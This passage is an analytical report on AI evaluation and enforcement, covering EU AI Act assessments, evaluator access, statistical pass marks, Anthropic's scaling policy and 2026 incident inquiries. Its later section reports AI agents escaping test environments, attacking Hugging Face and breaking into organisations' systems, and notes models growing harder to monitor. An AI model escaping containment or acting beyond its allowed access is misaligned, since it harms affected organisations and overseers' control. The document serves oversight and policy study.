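The AI Office is now checking how companies use external evaluators. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that its requests for information covered external evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the safety requests went to about ten companies and came with guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen said that evaluators needed great expertise and enough time. Both depend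 partly on the provider, which decides how early evaluators get the model.

### Self-assessment for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, which checks before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements. The rules for these systems start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. A company that sells software for sorting job applicants checks its own quality management and technical documents, then declares that the system complies. New York City requires an independent auditor for such software, but only to calculate impact ratios. The EU's self-assessment covers much more, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

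Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body.

A notified body can examine the training and test data and run its own tests if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It can get access to the trained model only when other reasonable means have failed. The AI Office can demand far more access from the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider generally chooses and pays the notified body, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

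Self-assessment keeps costs down when there are thousands of products, and a company that does it honestly will learn something about its risks. But self-assessment is weak evidence for enforcement, because it shows only that the company believes it complies. National authorities will have to test a sample of systems after sale, or a careless company will have little reason to fear being caught.

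### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both rely largely on companies' cooperation. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

Testing by an institute that can't fine companies suits risk management in some ways. A company may be more willing to share an unreleased model with such an institute, which can suggest fixes while there is still time to make them. The institute can also disagree with the company, as the British one did over GPT-6 Astra.

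But a company can withhold its next model. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the UK institute, which had tested the original Mythos, did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

The EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled during 2026 to get access to some leading models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, and they negotiated its type and scope for months. The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos and Fable, though it later eased the restrictions. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. It already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, as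 The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* reports.

Legal powers don't guarantee access. The AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models since August, but a foreign government could forbid a company from providing it. Constantin also reports that some lawyers say the AI Act's research exemption puts testing out of the Office's reach. If they are right, an institute that tests models by agreement with companies may see a dangerous model before the regulator can.

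### Too few people

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks.

Stein and colleagues thought a thorough evaluation could need up to a dozen people per threat. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. At that rate, testing one model for all four at once would take up to 48 people, more than the whole unit. The Office could test for one risk at a time, but a new model might replace the old one before testing finished.

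The EU AI Office can hire outsiders, but Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even thinner than the unit itself. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. That many staff could run about three such evaluations at once if nearly all of them were testers, which is unlikely because the Office also needs lawyers and people to read companies' reports.

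In November, the AI Office was seeking expert advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If this means placing testers inside companies, a small team could learn more from each visit and spend less time setting up access. The testers might also come to see problems as their hosts do, so the Office would need to rotate them.

### Licensed private verifiers

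Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors under public oversight to make up for the shortage of government testers. Auditors would get confidential access to a company's models, security and internal decisions. They would check its safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. This work combines compliance with risk management, and some auditors may be better at one than the other.

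Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it for advanced AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors get more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

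The proposal includes several protections against lenient auditors:

- Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait before taking up the new role.
- An accreditation programme would certify auditors. A separate body would supervise them and could withdraw accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of US listed companies.
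- Audit findings would expire when the model or the company's practices changed too much.

Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from such a system. That is a reason to look closely at who would pay, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025 that did not pass that year, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Its original version would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. This protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to seek the most lenient certifier.

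Licensing alone probably won't stop auditors from misreporting results for the companies that pay them. In Gujarat, certified pollution auditors often filed false reports when the plants they audited chose and paid them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. For the ten or so companies with the most advanced models, a regulator could collect a fee from each, assign the auditors itself and repeat the most important tests.

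## Setting the pass mark and reading the result

Even an independent tester with full access to a model can only estimate its performance. If a chatbot would answer 90% of all questions of a certain kind safely, one random sample of 1,000 questions might produce 893 safe answers and the next 908, with no change to the chatbot. A pass mark therefore needs a decision rule that specifies how to allow for sampling error when a score falls near the mark.

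### Guard bands

Laboratories that check scales, machine parts and food have dealt with measurement error in pass/fail decisions for decades. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal measurement standards, describes the simplest decision rule, simple acceptance, in which the tester compares the measured value with the legal limit and ignores the error. If the two are very close, the decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

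A guard band is the margin between the legal limit and the measured value that the tester uses as the cutoff. The guide's example is speeding tickets. If a police radar has a typical error of 2% and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver broke the 100 km/h limit, they should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. A driver measured at 104 km/h was very probably speeding but doesn't get a ticket.

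Measurement error counts against whoever has to prove the point, so a factory that has to show that its parts are within their limits needs a margin inside them. In 2012 the default rule in ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting machined parts, set the acceptance mark inside the limit by twice the typical error. By OIML's calculation, a part that passed had at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limit. The current edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), requires 95% confidence by default, which needs a narrower margin of about 1.65 times the typical error. A buyer who wants to reject a part as faulty has to show that it is outside the limit by a similar margin.

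Regulators can also use two marks in turn. The steroid nandrolone occurs naturally in some farm animals, so in OIML's example a sample breaks the rule only if it contains more than 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory's typical error is 0.20, and it treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or more, the level at which it is 95% sure the sample is over the limit. Suspect samples then go through a confirmation test. An AI regulator could use a cheap test to decide whom to investigate and a more rigorous one to decide whom to fine.

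Not every laboratory uses guard bands. Under TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022), the certification company ignores measurement error and leaves it out of the report unless a standard or the customer requires otherwise. UKAS, the British accreditation body, disagrees with this approach, and its *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains why simple acceptance criteria alone can't define a valid decision rule. Ignoring measurement error does little harm if the instrument is precise or if products are rarely close to the limit. Neither is a safe assumption for an AI test with a few hundred questions, especially if developers stop improving a model once it passes.

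### A 90% requirement and 1,000 questions

Suppose a law required a chatbot to answer at least 90% of certain questions safely, much as China's standard does, and a tester asked it 1,000 of them, chosen at random. A chatbot that only just complied, with a true rate of exactly 90%, would average 900 safe answers, and its score would typically vary by about 9.5 answers either way (√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1)).

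The binomial formula gives the exact chance of each score. This chatbot would score 916 or more in 4.9% of tests and 915 or more in 6.1%. So 916 is the lowest score that shows compliance at 95% confidence, because a chatbot that breaks the rule would reach it less than 5% of the time. The chatbot would score 883 or less in 4.3% of tests and 884 or less in 5.4%, so 883 is the highest score that shows a breach at the same confidence level. Scores from 884 to 915 don't show either compliance or a breach at that level.

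More questions make the uncertain range narrower:

| Questions | Shows compliance | Proves neither | Shows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 or more | 85 to 95 | 84 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 916 or more | 884 to 915 | 883 or fewer |
| 10,000 | 9,050 or more | 8,950 to 9,049 | 8,949 or fewer |

The mark depends on who has the burden of proof. If the provider had to demonstrate compliance before selling the chatbot, it would need a score of at least 916. If a regulator wanted to fine the provider afterwards, it would need a score of 883 or less, or about 870 to be as sure as the police in the speeding example. A score of exactly 900 would not be enough for the provider to demonstrate compliance or for the regulator to justify a fine.

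The next table compares these marks with a bare rule that passes any score of 900 or more.

| True rate | Chance of 900 or more | Chance of 916 or more | Chance of 883 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 17% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 90% | 53% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| 91% | 88% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 93% | Over 99.9% | 96% | Under 0.1% |

Under the bare rule, a chatbot with a true rate of 89% breaks the law but passes about one test in six. If the provider could run the test five times with fresh questions and report the best score, the chatbot's chance of passing would rise to about 60%. A decision rule therefore needs to limit retries, or at least require the provider to report every attempt.

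The bare rule also rewards small tests. With only 100 questions, the same chatbot would have a 45% chance of scoring 90 or more. A guard band reverses this incentive, because a provider that has to prove compliance must score 96% on 100 questions but only 91.6% on 1,000.

The guard band makes it harder for compliant providers to pass. A chatbot with a true rate of 91% complies with the law but would reach the pass mark of 916 only 28% of the time, so a developer who wanted to be fairly sure of passing would need a true rate of about 93%. The regulator would also struggle, proving a breach by the 89% chatbot in only one test in four. A tester would need about 10,000 questions to tell 89% from 90% with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

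#### Errors that more questions don't fix

These figures account only for random sampling error. OIML's guide assumes that the tester has already corrected for known systematic errors, which is harder with chatbots than with scales. Suppose the chatbot's true rate is 88% but the grader mistakenly passes a quarter of the unsafe answers. The measured rate will be about 91%, and a test with 10,000 questions would appear to prove compliance. A larger sample would make the tester more confident in the measured rate without correcting the grader's error.

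The questions may also be less varied than they look. If a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one ten times, and the chatbot treats all the versions alike, the 1,000 answers give only as much information as 100 would. The mark for showing compliance should then be 96%, even though the report lists 1,000 questions.

### What zero failures proves

For some dangers the acceptable failure rate is so low that a tester may see no failures. If a safeguard stops all of 300 randomly chosen attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. A safeguard that failed 1% of the time would stop all 300 only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300).

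A safeguard that failed once in 1,000 attempts would have a 74% chance of the same perfect score, so the result doesn't show that the safeguard never fails. If the service received a million such requests a day, a safeguard with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, the tester would need 2,995 attempts without a failure. As a rule of thumb, a test with zero failures rules out, at the same confidence level, failure rates above three divided by the number of attempts.

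Even that holds only for attempts like those in the sample. An attacker looks for a request that nearly works and keeps changing it, rather than picking requests at random, so testing 300 ordinary requests gives little evidence of how well the safeguard would withstand an attack.

### How bank supervisors handle the uncertain middle

Bank supervisors have a rule for inconclusive results. Large banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Each day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international banking rules, requires the bank to count its exceptions, which are the days in the past 250 trading days when its actual or hypothetical loss was larger than the estimate. The hypothetical loss is what the bank would have lost if it had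 kept the previous day's positions. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions.

The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, amber or red zone. The table's probabilities come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A model with 98% coverage underestimates the loss on 2% of days instead of 1%.

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in 250 days | 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 10 or more |
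| Multiplier for the capital requirement | 1.50 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Accurate model (99% coverage) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| Inaccurate model (98% coverage) | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| Inaccurate model (97% coverage) | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| Inaccurate model (95% coverage) | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Basel Committee decided against a single cut-off because no number of exceptions keeps both kinds of error low. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 43.9% of models with 98% coverage. If they moved the cut-off to seven, they would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 76.4% of models with 98% coverage.

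In the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to present more information about its model before the supervisor acts, and the capital requirement rises with each exception. The increase is meant to be large enough to bring the model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If daily gains and losses followed a normal distribution, the bank would need to raise its loss estimates by about 13% to correct this, and the multiplier rises by the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the bank to use the model.

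A day counts as an exception if the bank can't produce the loss figure or the estimate, which gives the bank a reason to keep good records. New York's audit formula for hiring tools, by contrast, leaves out applicants whose data are missing.

The bank also uses the model to manage its own risk, for example when it limits the size of its traders' positions. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) noted that many banks already made such comparisons routinely, so the supervisors were building on existing practice. If a model has six exceptions, the bank's risk managers want to know what it missed, perhaps a kind of loan whose price moved unexpectedly. The supervisor mainly needs to know how much more capital to require. Both can use the same count, and the bank has to explain each exception in writing anyway.

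Using one model for both purposes also limits cheating. The test penalises a bank for estimating its likely losses too low. The bank could avoid exceptions by exaggerating those losses, but its capital requirement would then go up.

The calculation assumes that exceptions are independent. But in a financial crisis, big losses come several days in a row, so an accurate model can have a worse year than the table suggests.

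An AI regulator could copy part of this scheme. A company might predict that its safeguard will miss at most 1% of planted attacks, then report the number of misses each quarter and face stricter duties as the count rises. The method would work less well for real misuse, because an AI company may never learn that someone got past its filters, whereas a bank sees its trading losses in its accounts the next day.

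### Claude Opus 4 and the danger that Anthropic couldn't rule out

A company's safety staff can act on a test result that would not be enough to prove a case in court. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which were stronger than any it had used before, although it had not established that the model needed them.

Anthropic's policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required the company to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold to keep its existing safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The threshold in question was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

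One of the tests was a trial on acquiring biological weapons. According to the summary in *Claude 4*, the control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's limit was 2.8 times. The model would have passed on that limit alone, but each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the control group's true average had been 22%, the ratio would have been 2.9. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

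Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the protections the company added. They include filters that check requests and answers for help with weapons, and a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. Anthropic accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate requests. It said it would keep testing and might relax the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

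The decision worked like a guard band, but Anthropic hadn't published how far below 2.8 the ratio had to be, so an outsider couldn't have predicted whether 2.2 would pass. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the danger at all. If the trial was a poor measure of the danger, a wider margin on its score would not have fixed that. Adding the protections would still have been reasonable, because their burden was small compared with the harm they were meant to prevent.

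#### The rule since 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it wanted (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar document, so Anthropic was doing some of that work without declaring that a model had crossed it.

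It rewrote the policy two weeks later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer contains the general rule that a model counts as over a threshold if the company can't show otherwise. The main parts of the present approach are these:

- Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against help with known chemical and biological weapons. An inconclusive test of that ability therefore no longer changes much.
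- Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that covers the evidence on its models and whether it believes they have crossed any thresholds. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.
- The policy recommends that every developer of models past a threshold make a "strong argument" that the danger is contained. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard by itself in all cases, because it thinks that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
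- For models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic promises to delay development and release if necessary in two situations. One is when it clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument for safety. The other is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Some thresholds are still worded so that doubt counts against the company. The one for misaligned models, for example, applies once it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. But when a model crosses a threshold, the company now mostly responds with an argument in a report instead of a fixed set of safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low",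 according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A graded rating gives the reader more information than a pass or fail, but it makes it harder to tell what Anthropic has to do in response.

Outsiders disagree about the change. In a list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was, on balance, better than keeping commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice.

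Both have a point. When nearly every result is inconclusive, a rule that treats uncertain models as dangerous requires the strongest safeguards for every new model, and a company under commercial pressure may drop the rule instead of following it. But anyone could check whether Anthropic had followed the old rule. Under the new one, critics have to argue with the company's reasoning, and much depends on whether the outside reviewers Anthropic invites are willing to say it is wrong.

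### One try or every try

The way a tester combines repeated attempts can matter more than the guard band. Suppose two models each answer 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails on the same 3% of questions, so its score stays at 97% however often the tester repeats them. The second has an independent 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If the tester counts a question as correct only when the model gets it right on all five attempts, the second model's score falls to about 86% (0.97^5).

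A single try at each question can't distinguish a model with a few fixed weaknesses from one that makes occasional mistakes everywhere. The tester should also reword the questions slightly, because a model may answer one version reliably and fail on another.

A model's best attempts matter most when a test measures how dangerous it is, which is why OpenAI allowed GPT-5.3-Codex 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle. Its worst attempts matter most when the test measures reliability, because a nurse who uses a model to check drug doses can't pick out its good answers afterwards.

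The company should measure a filter by its worst result, just as it should measure a dangerous ability by the model's best attempt. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.999^1000).

A legal requirement should also specify the scoring method. A rule that 90% of answers must be safe concerns the average answer, so asking each of many questions once is a fair test. The chatbot disclosure duty applies to every covered conversation, so its test should count any single failure. If the rule doesn't specify the method, companies can choose the one that gives them the best score. A company could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy for a model that answers only 86% of questions correctly on all five tries.

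### What a pass, a fail and an inconclusive result mean

The 1,000-question chatbot test is a convenient example, with scores of 920, 900 and 870.

| Score | For a regulator checking compliance | For a company managing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 920 (pass) | The provider has shown that it meets this requirement, if the questions and grading were sound | The average looks acceptable, but the company should still read the 80 unsafe answers |
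| 900 (inconclusive) | Neither side has proved its point, so the regulator can't impose a fine on this evidence and the provider can't claim to have proved compliance | The failure rate may be too high, so the company should add safeguards now and test further |
| 870 (fail) | There is strong evidence of a breach, and the regulator can order a correction or begin proceedings | The company should find the cause and decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw the chatbot |

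In enforcement, a pass settles whether a provider met one requirement, and a provider that passed honestly shouldn't be fined because somebody later thought of a different danger. In risk management, a pass is only a reason to move on to the next danger. Of 80 unsafe answers, two may help someone make a poison, and those matter more than the other 78.

When a chatbot fails an enforcement test, the regulator usually needs to check the grading and give the provider a chance to reply before imposing a penalty. An internal safety team that waited for the same certainty would leave users exposed in the meantime. It can restrict the chatbot the same day and lift the restriction if the result turns out to be a mistake, much as Anthropic reserved the right to do with Claude Opus 4.

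The two purposes differ most in how they treat an inconclusive result. If a regulator treats 900 as a reason to do nothing, providers will learn to run small tests, because a test with 100 questions is inconclusive for any score from 85 to 95. The regulator can prevent this without fining anyone. As in the amber zone of the banking rules, it can require a larger test, ask for an explanation of the failures and impose extra monitoring until the provider has a clear result.

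## When a company's own test results become evidence against it

The AI Office gets most of its information about a model from the company that built it. When the company's safety team tests the model to find out what could go wrong, the results it records may later help the Commission prove a breach.

### From a test log to a fine

The Office doesn't have to ask for incident reports or for the model reports that signatories of the Code of Practice send. The Code sets deadlines for the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

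A bad result that a company leaves out of its report can still reach the Commission through someone else who saw it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model.

If the documents raise questions, the Office usually starts with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange with the company's experts. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". They began in 2025, before the Office could issue fines. In March 2026, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026).

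A request for information is more formal. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn the company about fines, as the legal commentary on Mondaq explains. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

| Step | What the company provides | What can follow |
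|---|---|---|
| Model and incident reports | Test results, safeguards and an account of what went wrong | Questions from the AI Office |
| Technical compliance dialogue | Whatever it agrees to explain | A formal request, if the answers don't settle the matter |
| Request for information | Documents and answers by a deadline | A fine for no reply, or for a false, incomplete or misleading one |
| Evaluation | Access to the model | An order to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
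| Proceedings | A written answer to the preliminary findings | Closure of the case, or a fine |

The Commission can skip steps and can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, both for a misleading reply and for a failure to manage a systemic risk. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

Suppose the company whose model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, against a threshold of 20, reported only that result to the AI Office, but its logs show that an engineer with better tools got the model to complete 25 in the week before release. The second result is the most useful one the safety team has. To the AI Office, it's evidence that the company misreported its testing and released a model that exceeded the company's own threshold. If the company then denies in a formal reply that the second run took place,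 it commits a separate breach.

### The provider's safeguards

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure once the Commission considers a fine. After the Commission opens proceedings under Article 5, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 days to answer, up from 14 in the draft. The answer can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

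Three weeks is short for a technical dispute. The Code's suggested minimum for most tests is four weeks, so a company that wanted to rerun a disputed test properly would need an extension. The Commission can grant one if the company gives its reasons before the deadline.

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's regulation, the provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, can read most of the rest, and they can't pass it on to the company. They have a week to ask for a version they can share. The engineers who ran the original test may therefore never see some of the evidence about it.

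Article 9 protects business secrets, but anyone who volunteers documents is taken to agree that the Commission may disclose them under these rules. An external evaluator that volunteers its notes on a model should therefore expect the provider's lawyers to read them.

Article 10 gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if it continued, the day it stopped. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten. If a breach ended on 31 July 2026 and the Commission sent a request on 6 November, it would have until November 2031, and further steps could extend that to July 2036. Time spent on court challenges to the Commission's decision doesn't count. A company therefore needs to keep its test records for about a decade, if only to defend itself.

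If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 requires it to close the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if that decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly, so a company that has been cleared still has a reason to tell the Office about new dangers.

None of these articles limits how the Commission may use a company's own reports. The Commission can quote an incident report in its findings, and no rule lowers the fine because the company came forward. By contrast, when national authorities fine providers of AI systems, Article 99 of the AI Act requires them to consider whether the company itself reported the breach. Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, has no such requirement, but it does require fines to be proportionate, so the Commission could still take a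 company's openness into account.

#### Interim measures

Article 5(3) provides the power to keep a model off the market before proceedings open, through orders it calls interim measures. The power covers urgent risks to health and safety and to other public interests that the Act protects, and using it requires only a prima facie (first-sight) finding of an infringement.

Providers could object that this power might shut a company out of the EU market before anyone has proved a breach. A provider with €2 billion of annual sales in the EU would lose about €500 million in sales over three months, which could be more than the eventual fine. It would have no right to see the file at that stage, because access begins with the preliminary findings. The article also sets no end date. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the Commission a similar power, but only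 within proceedings and for a specified period. Providers could also argue that the Commission shouldn't create such a strong power in a regulation meant to settle procedure.

The argument for the power is that a regulator may need to act quickly. If a model is helping people attack hospitals, a regulator that had to send findings and wait three weeks for a reply would be too late. That justifies issuing an order quickly, but not keeping it in force indefinitely. An order that expired after, say, 30 days unless the Commission renewed it would stop the attacks just as fast and would force officials to look at the evidence again.

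Interim measures also make honest reporting riskier, because a company that tells the Office about an alarming test result may be supplying the prima facie evidence against itself.

### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two models had produced more than 700 agents that worked together on the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, giving Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

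Officials said on 31 July that the companies had told the Commission about both cases before the public heard of them, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported. But as of September, the AI Office had received no formal report of a May incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

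It isn't certain that OpenAI had to file an incident report, because the EU AI Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before the duty applies. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Commission then asked for more, though the sources disagree about when.

| Event | What the sources report | Likeliest date |
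|---|---|---|
| First requests, on security, outside testing and monitoring after release | Press reports of 26 August describe them as already sent. Mondaq gives 29 August | 26 August or just before |
| Questions about the incidents themselves | Bloomberg says October. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said on 9 November that they had gone out the previous Friday | 6 November |
| Replies to those questions | KultureGeek gives 24 November | Late November |

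Mondaq's August date is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and Euractiv had both reported the requests three days earlier. The autumn dates are harder to settle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. Virkkunen's speeches that month described the August requests, so some reports may have confused the two rounds, or officials may have approached the companies informally first. Virkkunen's statement is the most specific and fits KultureGeek's count of two requests to each company.

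In DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she said the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted in November.

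On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's official position was that it was still assessing the companies' replies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that this had not changed. Neither company had been found in breach.

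A company that answers the question about corrected practices with a full list of improvements shows that it took the incident seriously, as good risk management requires, but it also reveals to investigators which precautions were missing in July. In US federal courts, a plaintiff can't use later safety improvements to prove that the defendant was negligent. Articles 5 to 10 of the EU regulation contain no similar rule.

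### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act therefore doesn't cover the escapes. He told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes its testing environment as having been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation focused on when something goes on sale, and that these models reached real systems in another way.

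The Commission has given more than one answer. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main stage of its training, until its retirement. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said much the same on the record in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

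Article 55 helps the Commission because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That word would mean little if every event before release were exempt. But the exemption is written in general terms, and four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, read the current rules as not applying to the testing phase. Benifei also told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs, so he seems to think it can act once a model is on the market.

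The official's version would produce odd results. If the same mistake led one model to break into a server in Texas and another to break into a server in Lyon, the Commission could pursue only the second case, even though a safety team would treat the two incidents alike.

The exemption covers activity before a model goes on the market, so it's much weaker if customers could already buy the models that escaped, even if the company was testing them at the time. This may be why the Commission asked which models caused the incidents.

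Timing is also a difficulty. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, after the companies had disclosed the Hugging Face attack and Claude's three break-ins. A company fined for earlier conduct would probably go to court. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for failures that continued past that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company hadn't yet corrected.

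### Investigations in the United States

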